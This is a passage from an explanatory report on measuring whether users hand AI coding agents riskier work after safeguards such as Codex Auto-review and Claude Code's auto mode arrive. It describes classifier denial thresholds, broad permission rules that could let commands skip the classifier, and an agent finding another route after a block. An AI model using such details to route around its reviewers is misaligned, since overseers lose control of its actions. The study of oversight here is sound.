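Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI that shows how large a mechanical change can be. Codex took 10,000 actions, and 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed approval to leave it, and with manual approval each would have interrupted a person. OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate agent that decides on such requests, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. The other three stopped the work and went to the user.

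Interruptions fell from 720 to three, or by 99.6%, for the same 10,000 actions. The share of actions that ran without a person's approval rose from 92.8% to 99.93%. The comparison assumes that users asked for the same things and read just as carefully, yet on a dashboard the change would look like a collapse in supervision. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the kind of work and the sandbox setup.

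Average review time can even rise when the user treats each request exactly as before. Suppose the user spends two seconds on each of 717 routine requests and 20 seconds on each of the three difficult ones. With manual approval, the average is 2.1 seconds. With Auto-review, only the three difficult requests remain, so the average is 20 seconds. This almost tenfold increase could be mistaken for greater care, even though total review time has fallen by 96%.

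Permission grants also fall when users see fewer prompts. If a user clicks "don't ask again" on 5% of prompts, 720 prompts lead to 36 new rules, while three prompts usually lead to none. Auto mode in Claude Code also suspends existing rules broad enough to let any code run, because commands could use them to skip the classifier. These rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode, so the number of stored rules overstates what the agent may do in auto mode.

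Safeguards can cause interruptions too. Auto-review stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The prompts that follow come only from sessions with repeated denials or blocks, so comparing them with ordinary prompts would be misleading.

Finally, a safeguard changes which actions an agent completes. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. If a safeguard blocks an agent from deleting a directory and the agent moves it to a backup folder instead, the log contains one more completed reversible action and one fewer irreversible one. The share of completed actions that are irreversible could therefore fall even while users hand over riskier work.

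### Measures that survive the safeguard

A useful measure should reflect a choice that users can make both with and without the safeguard. The best candidate is the risk of the task as requested. A grader reads the user's request and the state of the project at that moment, then estimates how much damage a careless agent could do. The grader does not see what happened next, so blocks and safer alternatives cannot affect the grade. A request to change a live database is risky even if the safeguard stops every dangerous command that follows.

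This measure needs the text of the request. Anthropic always includes prompts and tool inputs in the logs it exports from Claude Cowork, but Claude Code leaves out prompt text unless the customer turns it on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, automatic reviews in the Codex app can include a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. These could help, but they exist only for actions the reviewer examined, so an analyst would have to run the same reviewer silently for users who approve manually.

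Short requests are difficult to grade for risk because "Fix the deployment" could mean correcting a spelling mistake or rebuilding a company's servers. Grading whole tasks is still better than adding up grades for single calls. If errors were independent, a grader with a 1% false-positive rate per call would wrongly flag at least one call in 63% of harmless 100-call tasks.

New permission grants remain a useful signal if analysts count the ones users make outside prompts, such as connecting the agent to a mailbox, letting it write to another directory or opening its network access. Users can make these changes however many prompts the product shows. Claude Code logs connections to outside tool servers, including reconnections, so analysts should count only the first connection to each server. They should also exclude changes that an administrator made for everyone.

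Interruptions show that someone was watching, provided analysts exclude those the safeguard caused. Analysts should count interruptions per hour the agent ran, because longer turns give users more time to step in. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 7% came because users had enough help to continue alone, and 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. A faster model could therefore reduce interruptions even if users were just as careful. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so the groups being compared should have similar experience.

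Many people check an agent's work only when it is finished. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners set limits in advance, watch the agent as it runs or review the result afterwards, and that their approach varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. For code, reviewing afterwards usually means reading a diff, which shows the lines that changed. If approvals fall while diff reading rises, people may have switched to another kind of supervision. Later review could work just as well for reversible changes, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

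Claude Code's documented events do not include one for when a user opens a diff, so a company would have to add it or use records from its code-hosting site. Codex counts how often users undo its work. An undo suggests that someone looked at the result, but a falling count could mean either that users are reviewing less or that the agent is making fewer mistakes.

Analysts can compare review times when both groups see the same prompts. Under Auto-review, Codex still asks the user directly before it operates a new application on their computer, so analysts could compare how long people in each group take to answer those requests. A company could also have people in both groups review a small random sample of all requests. People who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully. That would be a real change in behaviour, but it would apply only to the requests they still see, while the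 safeguard decides the rest.

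## Staged rollouts and difference-in-differences

Even a measure that the safeguard cannot distort shows only how users behaved with the safeguard in place. To estimate how they would have behaved without it, analysts need a comparison group. The most reliable way to get one is to randomize who receives the safeguard first.

### Randomising the order of a rollout

Companies often release a feature in stages, starting with a small share of accounts and checking for faults before extending it to the rest. If a random draw decides which accounts come first, the accounts still waiting are a control group, and the release becomes an experiment like the one with the Munich taxis. The company should fix the list of eligible users before the first stage and record each user's place in the order. Where colleagues share projects, it should assign whole teams, because one person's safeguard can change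 how a teammate works.

Analysts then estimate the intention-to-treat effect by comparing everyone in the early group with everyone in the waiting group, even people who switched the safeguard off on the first day. Comparing users with non-users instead would mix the safeguard's effect with existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. For example, Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but developers who turn on a new mode may have been busier to begin with. Comparing by assignment does dilute the effect. If half of the early group uses the safeguard and the other half works as before, the intention-to-treat effect is half the effect on those who use it, though analysts who know the take-up rate can correct for this.

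A randomised rollout can also provide all three quantities in the offset share. Harm in the waiting group stands in for H before the safeguard, and harm in the early group is H after. To estimate H with unchanged users, the company can run the safeguard silently on the waiting group's actions and record what it would have blocked. This estimate is approximate because the silent run cannot show what the agent would have tried after a block.

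The two groups have to differ in access for long enough to measure an effect. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a developer types. One unnamed company invited 3,054 developers in random order, and some teams got access only six weeks before others. Using the random dates, they estimated that Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 54%, with a standard error of 43 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 30% to a rise of almost 140%, so this trial alone is weak evidence about Copilot's effect.

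Slow take-up shortens the useful period further. In the trial at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders sent more than five months into the trial raised the share to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial about two months later because developers in the control group wanted access too. Studies of safeguards face a further delay, since users may need weeks of uneventful use before they trust a safeguard with riskier work.

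Large differences between users also make the estimate less precise. Suppose users average eight irreversible actions a week with a standard deviation of 24, because a few people account for much of the total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise from one week's data, a company would need about 2,260 users in each group, or about 14,100 for a 10% rise. Adjusting for each user's behaviour before the rollout would cut these numbers roughly in half if past and present behaviour had a correlation of 0.7, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

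A staged rollout already makes most users wait for a safeguard, so randomizing the order adds no harm unless the company lengthens the wait for the experiment. This answers the objection some companies may have to withholding a safeguard that probably works.

### Separating protection from belief

Users respond to the protection they think they have. If a company adds a nightly backup without telling users, they have no reason to take more risks, but they may become less careful after reading about a safeguard that barely works. When a rollout turns on a safeguard and announces it at the same time, analysts cannot separate the effect of the safeguard from the effect of the announcement.

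A two-by-two test can separate the effect of the safeguard from the effect of announcing it. The company randomises both, which makes four groups. In the invented figures below, the outcome is the share of requested tasks that a grader rates as risky without knowing whether the user had the safeguard.

| | Users not told | Users told |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Safeguard on | 4.1% | 6.0% |

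The safeguard on its own raises the share by only 0.1 points. The announcement raises it by 1.6 points among unprotected users and by 1.9 points among protected ones, so belief accounts for nearly all of the response. The extra 0.3 points could come from users who test the claim and find it to be true.

The group at the top right is a problem because the company would be telling unprotected people that they are protected, and some might lose data as a result. The company can leave that group out and still learn most of what it needs. Adding a silent safeguard adds 0.1 points, and announcing it adds another 1.9. A simpler design gives everyone the safeguard and randomises only whether they are told about it, which measures the effect of belief without leaving anyone less protected. Researchers who want all four groups can use a test environment where nothing of value is at stake, though people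 may take different risks there.

A silent rollout is possible only for safeguards that users cannot see. Users could go months without noticing a classifier that runs behind the existing permission prompts, but they would notice within an hour if it replaced the prompts. Claude Code makes this change visible by design, showing a notice the first time its built-in default starts a session in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

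A message can also change behaviour just by reminding people that the product exists. Microsoft's email to the early group described Copilot as a way to be more productive, while the control group got no message, so the trial measured the combined effect of the tool and the email. In a test of a safeguard, users who are not told about it should get a message of similar length about something unrelated to risk.

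### Comparing changes when nobody randomised

Companies often give a safeguard to one group of customers first for commercial reasons, so the groups may differ in many ways. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the group that got the safeguard and subtracts the change in the group that did not. Comparing the groups only after the launch would mix their existing differences with the safeguard's effect. Comparing the same users before and after the launch would mix in other changes, such as a new model or a busy season, that may have affected everyone's behaviour.

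Suppose the irreversible share moves as follows, in another invented example:

| | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the safeguard | 0.80% | 1.30% | +0.50 points | 1.63 |
| Users without it | 0.70% | 0.85% | +0.15 points | 1.21 |
| Estimated effect | | | +0.35 points | 1.34 |

To see why the subtraction works, write each share as a sum:

share = group level + period effect + safeguard effect

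The last term applies only to users who have the safeguard. The group level is the same before and after, so it cancels out of each group's change over time. Both groups' changes include the change in the period effect, and the change among users with the safeguard also includes the safeguard effect. Subtracting the other users' change from theirs leaves the safeguard effect, +0.35 points.

This depends on the parallel trends assumption, that without the safeguard both groups would have changed by the same amount. Under that assumption, the protected users would have reached 0.95% instead of 1.30%. The 0.95% is a projection, like the one in Peltzman's study, although here a comparison group supports it.

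The scale matters because two groups that start from different levels cannot follow parallel trends on both scales unless nothing changes. If the change common to both groups is a percentage, the protected users would have reached 0.97%, and the effect is the ratio 1.34. The two versions nearly agree here. But suppose the protected users went from 0.80% to 1.00% and the others from 0.20% to 0.35%. The difference-in-differences is then +0.05 percentage points, which suggests compensation, while the ratio is 0.71, which suggests that users became more careful.

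The ratio is usually the better choice for risk compensation because the parts of the harm formula multiply. If the irreversible share rises by a factor of 1.34 and nothing else changes, the rise cancels about 8% of the engineering effect of a safeguard that stops 80% of harmful actions, and 34% of the effect of one that stops 50%. Analysts should choose the scale before looking at the results. They should also avoid taking the logarithm of each user's count, since many users have no irreversible actions in a given week and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Cui and colleagues had this problem with pull requests, so they divided the effects by the control group's average and, as a check, fitted a Poisson model, which estimates ratios and allows for zeros.

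The estimate of +0.35 points would have a margin of error of about 0.12 points if each of the four shares came from 100,000 independent actions. But the actions are not independent, because one user's database migration can produce hundreds of irreversible actions at once. Analysts should calculate the error from differences between users, or between teams or companies if the safeguard was given to whole teams or companies at once, which can leave very few independent observations. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes a University of Chicago study in which organisations that made the agent their default merged 39% more pull requests. The study compared 24 organisations with eight others, so an unusual quarter at one or two of the eight could have changed the result noticeably.

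Cui and colleagues applied both methods to the same developers, which gives a rare chance to compare them. The estimates are for the effect of using Copilot on completed pull requests, with standard errors in brackets:

| Company | From random assignment | From difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% (13) | 8% (2) |
| Accenture | 18% (19) | 53% (9) |
| Unnamed company | 54% (43) | 2% (2) |

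The difference-in-differences estimates are much more precise than the experimental ones, but they depend on when developers chose to start using Copilot. They are lower than the experimental estimates at two companies and higher at the third, so no single correction would make the two sets match. The confidence intervals overlap at all three companies, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. The small standard errors in the right-hand column do not account for the possibility that early and late adopters would have followed different trends even without Copilot.

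### Checking the trends

An event-study plot helps to judge whether the groups were following the same trend before the launch. It shows the estimated gap between them in each month before and after the launch, relative to a baseline month. The gaps before the launch should be close to zero. If the users who later received the safeguard were already moving towards riskier work, the safeguard did not start that shift.

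*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used this check in a study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study identified 806 open-source projects that had saved a Cursor configuration file and dated adoption from the first such file. To make parallel trends more plausible, it matched these projects with 1,380 others that used the same programming language and had a similar history of activity over the preceding months. For all five outcomes, a joint test found no significant gaps six to two months before adoption.

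The Cursor study left out the month just before adoption because developers may have tried Cursor before saving the file. Changing behaviour before the official date is called anticipation. An announced safeguard could also lead users to delay work. If they know that rollback arrives next week, they may put off a risky migration until then, which lowers the risk before launch and raises it afterwards. The estimate would then exaggerate the lasting response, and there might be none if the safeguard only changed the timing of the work. The baseline should therefore end before the announcement, and analysts should check whether the rise fades once users have finished the postponed work.

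*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) contains a warning sign of this sort. Code complexity rose by about 35% in projects that began to receive pull requests written by agents. But in the 167 projects that already used AI-assisted editors, complexity was significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal and colleagues saw only isolated early gaps and no sustained trend. That is a reasonable reading, since a few of many estimates will be significant by chance, but some of the 35% in that group could reflect a difference that already existed.

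A comparison can pass the check for parallel trends before launch and still be biased. The pre-launch estimates may be too noisy to reveal a trend large enough to explain the whole result, and earlier data can't rule out an event that affects only one group in the launch month. The economists Rambachan and Roth proposed reporting how large a departure from parallel trends would have to be to overturn the result. One version of their method assumes that, without the launch, the gap between the groups would have shifted from one month to the next by at most M times its largest monthly shift before launch.

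In the invented example, suppose the gap never shifted by more than 0.05 points in a month before the launch. With M = 1, the true effect in the first month, estimated at +0.35 points, could be anywhere from +0.30 to +0.40, before allowing for sampling error. M would have to reach 7 for the range to include zero. But shifts can add up, so if the estimate is still +0.35 in the third month, three shifts in the same direction could explain it with M at only about 2.3. If the groups could easily drift apart twice as fast after the launch as they did before, the first month's estimate is still convincing, but the third month's is much less so.

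### When groups get the safeguard at different dates

A staggered rollout has many launch dates. For years the usual method for analyzing one was a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives each user and each period its own constant and estimates a single effect for having the safeguard. Goodman-Bacon showed that this estimate is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data, including some that use people who already have the safeguard as controls for people who are just getting it.

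An invented example with two teams shows the damage. Nothing except the safeguard changes over the three months. Each team's irreversible share rises by 0.2 points in its first month with the safeguard. In the second month, the share is 0.6 points above its starting level because people have come to trust the safeguard.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, safeguard from month 2 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
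| Team B, safeguard from month 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

From month 1 to month 2, Team A rises by 0.2 points while Team B stays level, which correctly gives +0.2. From month 2 to month 3, Team B rises by 0.2, but Team A rises by 0.4 as its trust grows. Using Team A as the control therefore gives −0.2, which wrongly suggests that the safeguard made Team B more careful. Two-way fixed effects weights these comparisons equally here, so the estimated effect is zero even though both teams took more risks. Research on risk compensation is especially prone to this error because we would expect the response to grow with trust.

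Callaway and Sant'Anna, also economists, avoid it by estimating a separate effect for each launch group and each period:

effect for group g in period t = (change in group g since just before its launch) − (change over the same time among users who still lack the safeguard in period t)

For Team A in month 2 this gives +0.2 points, with Team B as the control. In month 3 both teams have the safeguard, so neither team's effect can be estimated. A third team that never gets the safeguard and stays at 0.8% would provide a control. The estimated effects would then be +0.2 points in month 2 and +0.6 in month 3 for Team A, and +0.2 in month 3 for Team B. Averaging these by time since launch shows the response growing from 0.2 to 0.6 points. A company planning a staged rollout should therefore keep a small random group without the safeguard until the end.

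He et al. used a related method from Borusyak et al. It fits a model to observations from projects that never adopted Cursor and from adopters before they adopted it. The model then predicts what each adopter's outcomes would have been in later months without Cursor. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted values.

With this method, He and colleagues found that adopters' codebases became 42% more complex, with a confidence interval of about 27% to 57%, and produced 30% more warnings from automated code checks. Both increases lasted. Projects also added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months. Much of the added complexity came with larger codebases. In a separate model that controlled for size and recent activity, adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9%. A safeguard study would likewise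 need to distinguish users who do more work from users who do riskier work.

He and colleagues suspect that developers started out enthusiastic, became frustrated and partly gave up on Cursor. The same burst would appear if teams adopted Cursor just as they began a large piece of work, and matching on past activity doesn't account for upcoming plans. The configuration file shows only that someone set Cursor up, not how much the team used it. When He and colleagues limited the analysis to projects where Cursor adopters wrote at least 80% of the changes, the effects on quality were larger. This makes it more likely that Cursor played a part, though the most committed users may also have had the most ambitious plans.

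### Claude Code's switch to automatic review

The closest thing to a public natural experiment with an agent safeguard took place in August 2026. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode, its reviewing classifier, would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the change took effect on 14 August. Customers on the Enterprise plan, the API and outside cloud platforms could opt in, and Anthropic planned to change their default "in the coming month". Users who had pinned another default kept it, though some saw a one-time question about switching.

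The Enterprise default changed in the second half of September. According to Anthropic's documentation of the permission modes, auto mode is the default on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* (2026) dates version 2.1.277 to 18 September, and Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, described the new default on 28 September. The two groups therefore had different defaults for five to six and a half weeks, about as long as the contrast lasted in the unnamed company's Copilot trial.

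Anthropic could use the logs to compare the change in the risk of requested tasks among Pro, Max and Team users with the change among Enterprise and API users. To estimate an intention-to-treat effect, it would group users by the plan they had on 6 August, before the announcement, and keep those with pinned settings in the analysis.

Several features of the switch would blur the comparison:

- Many people in both groups had used auto mode already. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a preview for Team users, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days, and Anthropic's *whats new* (2026) dates that preview to March. Some customers had even made it their own default, such as Garner Health for all 550 employees.
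- Both groups could read the announcement, with its claim that auto mode catches far more dangerous commands than people do. If Enterprise users relaxed after reading it, the comparison would understate the response.
- On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the classifier, while Enterprise and API users continued to pay. The charge was small, but it changed for only one of the groups, and a week before the default did.
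- In the week of the switch, Claude Code also began to let Claude pass side tasks to copies of itself by default. Claude Fable 5.1, a new model, followed around 1 September. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of such changes only if they affected both groups equally.
- Some people did not get the new default on time. It required a recent version of Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Changelog* records a fault, fixed around the end of August, that started the first session of some new installations in manual mode.

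Most of these problems reduce the contrast between the groups, so a finding of no difference would be weak evidence against risk compensation. A clear rise in task risk beginning on 14 August would be more informative. But individual subscribers and large companies do different work and may follow different calendars in late summer, so analysts would need to check for a similar rise in the same weeks of earlier months and, if possible, of the previous year.

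The September change offers little chance to repeat the test because almost nobody was left by then to serve as a control. Comparing Enterprise users with Pro users who had switched five weeks earlier would repeat the mistake in the two-team example, unless the Pro users' behaviour had already settled. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, did keep manual approval as their default, but they are a small group whose unusual work and rules make them a poor match for everyone else.

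On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users, with Enterprise again to follow later. This further round allows the same comparison, with the same weakness that the order of rollout depends on users' plans and is not random.

A large customer can run a better test without waiting for Anthropic. Claude Code lets administrators set the default mode for a machine, a project or a whole organisation, so they could keep a randomly chosen half of their teams on manual approval for three months and give the other half auto mode.

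## When a safeguard reaches every user at once

When a safeguard goes live for every user on the same day, analysts have no comparison group, so they have to forecast what users would have done without it. They can base the forecast on the product's past data, on other data series that the launch did not affect, or on both.

### Projecting the old trend forward

In an interrupted time series, analysts fit a line to the product's own data from the weeks before the launch, extend it past the launch, and measure the response as the gap between the line and what users actually did. Epidemiologists often use this method for laws that cover a whole country. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) applies it to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Hospital admissions for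 heart attacks and similar events dropped 11% below the earlier trend.

The usual model is a segmented regression, in which both the level and the slope can change at the launch:

Y = β0 + β1 × T + β2 × X + β3 × (T − T0) × X + error

- Y is the outcome in week T, and T0 is the launch week.
- X is 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards.
- β0 is the starting level, and β1 is the weekly rise before the launch.
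- β2 is the jump at the launch, and β3 is the change in the weekly rise.

In an invented example, the share of requested tasks that a grader rates as risky starts at 3.00% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a week until the safeguard launches in week 26. If that trend had continued, the share would have been 3.52% in the launch week and 3.76% twelve weeks later. The actual shares are 3.62% and 4.22%, which are 0.10 and 0.46 points higher. The level change is therefore 0.10 points, and the slope change is (0.46 − 0.10) ÷ 12 = 0.03 points a week. Comparing the averages before and after the launch would exaggerate the response, because the old trend alone would have raised the average by about 0.4 points.

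The last term of the equation is easy to get wrong. The 2016 tutorial used T instead of T − T0, an error that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected in their *Corrigendum to* the tutorial. With T alone, β2 measures the gap at week zero instead of at the launch. In the example, β2 would be 0.10 − 0.03 × 26 = −0.68 points, and an analyst might report that users had suddenly become much more careful.

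### A launch-week spike or growing trust

Risk compensation probably grows as users come to trust the safeguard, but curiosity affects behavior sooner. In the first week, people may test the safeguard on a daring task or run risky jobs they had put off, then return to their old habits. The table shows an invented example of each response, in percentage points above the projected trend.

| Week after launch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
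|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Growing trust | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

An analyst who stopped after two weeks would find an average response of 0.45 points for the spike and 0.08 points for growing trust, although only the response to growing trust lasts. A straight line fitted to all twelve weeks of the spike starts 0.30 points above the projection and ends 0.11 points below it, which would wrongly suggest that users ended up more careful than before. Giving each of the first few weeks its own term avoids this error.

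Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the shape of the response before looking at the outcome, because trying several shapes and keeping the best will sometimes produce an apparent effect from random noise. A sensible choice for risk compensation is a short bump at launch plus a change in slope that begins a few weeks later.

### Autocorrelation and seasons

Ordinary regression treats each week as independent evidence, but busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks because the same project or deadline affects both. This autocorrelation makes estimates look more precise than they are. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring weeks and halves with each further week of separation, 26 weeks give about as much information about the average as nine independent weeks. A nominal 95% confidence interval that ignored this would contain the true average only about 74% of the time.

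The Breusch–Godfrey test checks for autocorrelation in a fitted model's residuals. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, found autocorrelation with this test and therefore used Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between nearby months. Its model has one break for a new vaccine schedule in July 2014 and another for public health restrictions in January 2020. An analyst could likewise add a second break for a new AI model that arrives some weeks after the safeguard, but can't separate the two effects if both arrive in the same week.

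Seasonal changes in usage can also look like a response to the safeguard. If a safeguard launches in mid-August, many users return from holiday soon afterwards and start larger projects. Analysts can adjust for the month of the year, but they need several years of data to do it well, and many agent products haven't existed that long. In the smoking study, adjusting for seasons and for extra variation in the monthly counts barely changed the estimate, but it widened the interval from about 8–14% to 5–16%.

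### Borrowing a trend from other series

A control series has the same seasonal patterns as the product and also reflects shocks that aren't seasonal. *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan, 1988) compared each of the first eight American states to pass a belt law with a neighbouring state that had none. It also tracked deaths among people the laws did not cover. Front-seat deaths per mile driven fell by 8.7%, while the rates for rear-seat passengers and for people outside cars did not change.

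Britain's seat belt law covered the whole country from 31 January 1983, so there was no neighbouring region without the law to use for comparison. *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986) instead used a structural time-series model, which lets the trend and seasonal pattern change over time. Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, quotes their finding that 23% fewer car drivers were killed or seriously injured. The changes for rear passengers (+3%), pedestrians (−0.5%) and cyclists (+5%) were not statistically significant.

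Pedestrian deaths are a poor control for measuring how seat belts affect deaths inside cars. Weather and holidays affect both, but risk compensation could also raise pedestrian deaths, and Cohen and Einav looked for it there. Suppose a seat belt law cut occupant deaths by 10% and more careless driving raised pedestrian deaths by 5%. Using pedestrian deaths as the control would give an estimated benefit of 15%, which counts the harm from compensation as a benefit of the law. If compensation could affect a series, analysts should treat that series as an outcome and look for controls elsewhere.

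Often no single series is a good match. A synthetic control, as Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, defines it, is a weighted average of several untreated series:

synthetic value = w1 × control 1 + w2 × control 2 + …

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Analysts choose them so that the mixture matches the treated series as closely as possible before the launch. The estimated effect in each later week is the actual value minus the synthetic one. To study how reunification in 1990 affected incomes in West Germany, Abadie and two colleagues built a synthetic West Germany that was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. It followed the real country closely from 1960 to 1990, while a plain average of the 16 candidate countries did not.

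Suppose that 3.5% of a coding agent's tasks are risky, compared with 3.0% for an office agent and 4.25% for a browser agent. Weighting the office agent by 0.6 and the browser agent by 0.4 reproduces the 3.5%. If their shares later rise to 3.2% and 4.5%, the synthetic share is 3.72%, and an actual share of 4.1% for the coding agent implies a response of 0.38 percentage points. Any two controls on either side of a single number can be weighted to match it, so the mixture has to follow the real series through many weeks of ups and downs. If the coding agent had a larger share of risky tasks than every control, no weighted average could reach its level, though analysts might still be able to match its changes.

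In *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015) combine control series with a drifting trend and, where needed, a seasonal pattern. They allow negative weights on the controls. They start by assuming that only a few of the controls matter, and they average over many possible combinations of them. This produces a range of forecasts for each day, and the range widens with time since the launch.

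One test of the model used an advertising campaign that ran in a randomly chosen 95 of 190 American regions. The standard analysis of this experiment found 84,700 extra clicks. The model estimated 88,400 when it used the regions without advertisements as controls, and 85,900 when it used only web searches related to the advertiser's industry. Its intervals were much wider, at about 12–30% compared with 19–22% for the standard analysis. The close match is encouraging, but an effect of about 20% is fairly easy to detect. In simulations, the model missed effects of 1% or less about 90% of the time.

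### Microsoft's command-line agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, applied this model inside Microsoft. They studied engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026. For controls, they took engineers who never used either tool, divided them at random into ten groups, and averaged each group's merged pull requests per day. They fitted the model to the 461 days before the rollout and forecast the 115 days after it.

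The early adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model forecast, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, and the intervals overlap, so there is no clear sign that it was fading. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a false rollout date of 6 October 2025 and found an effect of −1.1%, with an interval of −10.6% to +8.6%.

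This check makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead in the autumn, but it cannot detect a difference that began in January. The adopters chose to use the tools, and as in the Cursor study, some may have started just as they began a large project. Ten control series don't solve this, because they are random slices of one population and all differ from the adopters in the same way. Excluding everyone who ever used the tools may have made this worse. An engineer who became busy in February and then started using a tool would be excluded from the controls, leaving less busy people and making the gain look larger.

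The study measures output, not risk, and the tools are not safeguards. An analyst could run the same model on the daily share of risky requests. But if every user got the safeguard, the analyst would have no non-adopters for the control series.

### Possible controls for an agent product

The same company's other products can serve as a comparison because they have many of the same users and are affected by the same calendar events, but users may move work between products. Suppose a coding agent and an office agent handle equal numbers of tasks, and 4.0% of each agent's tasks are risky. After the coding agent gains a safeguard, users shift some risky work to it from the office agent, and the shares become 4.3% and 3.7%. Subtracting the office agent's change from the coding agent's gives an apparent response of 0.6 percentage points, even though users delegate no more risky work in total.

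Rival companies' products have the same problem, and their logs are private. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) point out in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* that developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot when the country blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The ban therefore showed the effect of losing one product while other AI help remained available.

If a safeguard reaches some regions later than others, the delayed regions can serve as a good control group until they receive it. OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes a similar delay for Codex's ability to operate desktop applications, which was at first unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. But OpenAI's *Now in Europe* announced the feature there together with a browser extension and a memory feature that is off by default in those regions, so an analyst could not use that second launch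 to isolate the effect of any one of them.

Users may also get around a regional limit. Italian searches for "VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location, rose during Italy's ChatGPT ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban cut Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%. If a fifth of the developers had kept their access through a VPN, the loss among the rest would have been 8.7 ÷ 0.8 = 10.9%.

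People on old versions of the client software also lack the safeguard, but they are not a random group. Organisations can set a minimum and a maximum version of Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026), so some of these people will work at cautious companies, while others will rarely open the product. The group also changes as its more active members update. Analysts should therefore fix its membership before the launch, for example by choosing organisations that had already capped their version.

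The last option for a control is a type of action the safeguard does not cover. A sandbox for shell commands does not restrict emails, so the risk of email tasks could show how much risk would have changed anyway because of the season or a busy quarter. But users who trust the sandbox may also trust the agent more in general and give it riskier emails to send. The control would then rise with the outcome and hide part of the response, as with the pedestrian deaths. Abadie notes that a contaminated control can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. If reunification also hurt Austria's economy, the estimated loss to West Germany is a lower bound. Likewise, if the sandbox could only have made email tasks riskier, the estimated response is a lower bound.

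### Testing the forecast on false launches

A placebo test repeats the analysis for a case where the true effect should be zero. Abadie and colleagues moved German reunification back to 1980 in their data. The synthetic country still followed the real one for the next ten years, and the gap opened only around 1990. An agent company could rerun its analysis as if its safeguard had launched in each of 40 earlier weeks. If six of these false launches produced a response as large as the real one, the real one would not stand out. Before the real launch, a company can also use a false launch in past data to estimate how large an effect would have to be to stand out, as Brodersen and colleagues suggest.

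Analysts can also repeat the analysis on each control series as if it had received the safeguard, then compare those effects with the real product's. With ten controls, the real product would show the largest effect by chance one time in 11, or about 9% of the time. Getting that down to 5% takes at least 19 controls, probably more than most agent companies have.

A placebo outcome is a measure that the safeguard should not change. Brodersen and colleagues checked clicks in the regions without advertisements and found a change of 2%, with an interval of −6% to +10%. For an agent, a good choice is the scores the grader gives a fixed set of old transcripts each week. If those scores jump at launch, the grader has changed. The mix of programming languages in users' projects could also reveal a change in who is using the product.

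A leave-one-out check drops each control in turn and repeats the estimate. The German result held when any one country was dropped. If dropping the browser agent makes an apparent response disappear, the analyst should find out whether something unusual happened to that agent.

None of these checks can separate the safeguard's effect from that of another change that reaches the same users in the same week, such as a new model. The method also needs a clear starting date. Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026, five weeks before it became the default on some plans. A jump in August would therefore show the effect of the new default among people who could already use the safeguard. An analyst could treat the first preview in March as the launch, as Abadie advises when people react early, but the forecast would then have to cover almost five months before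 the default changed.

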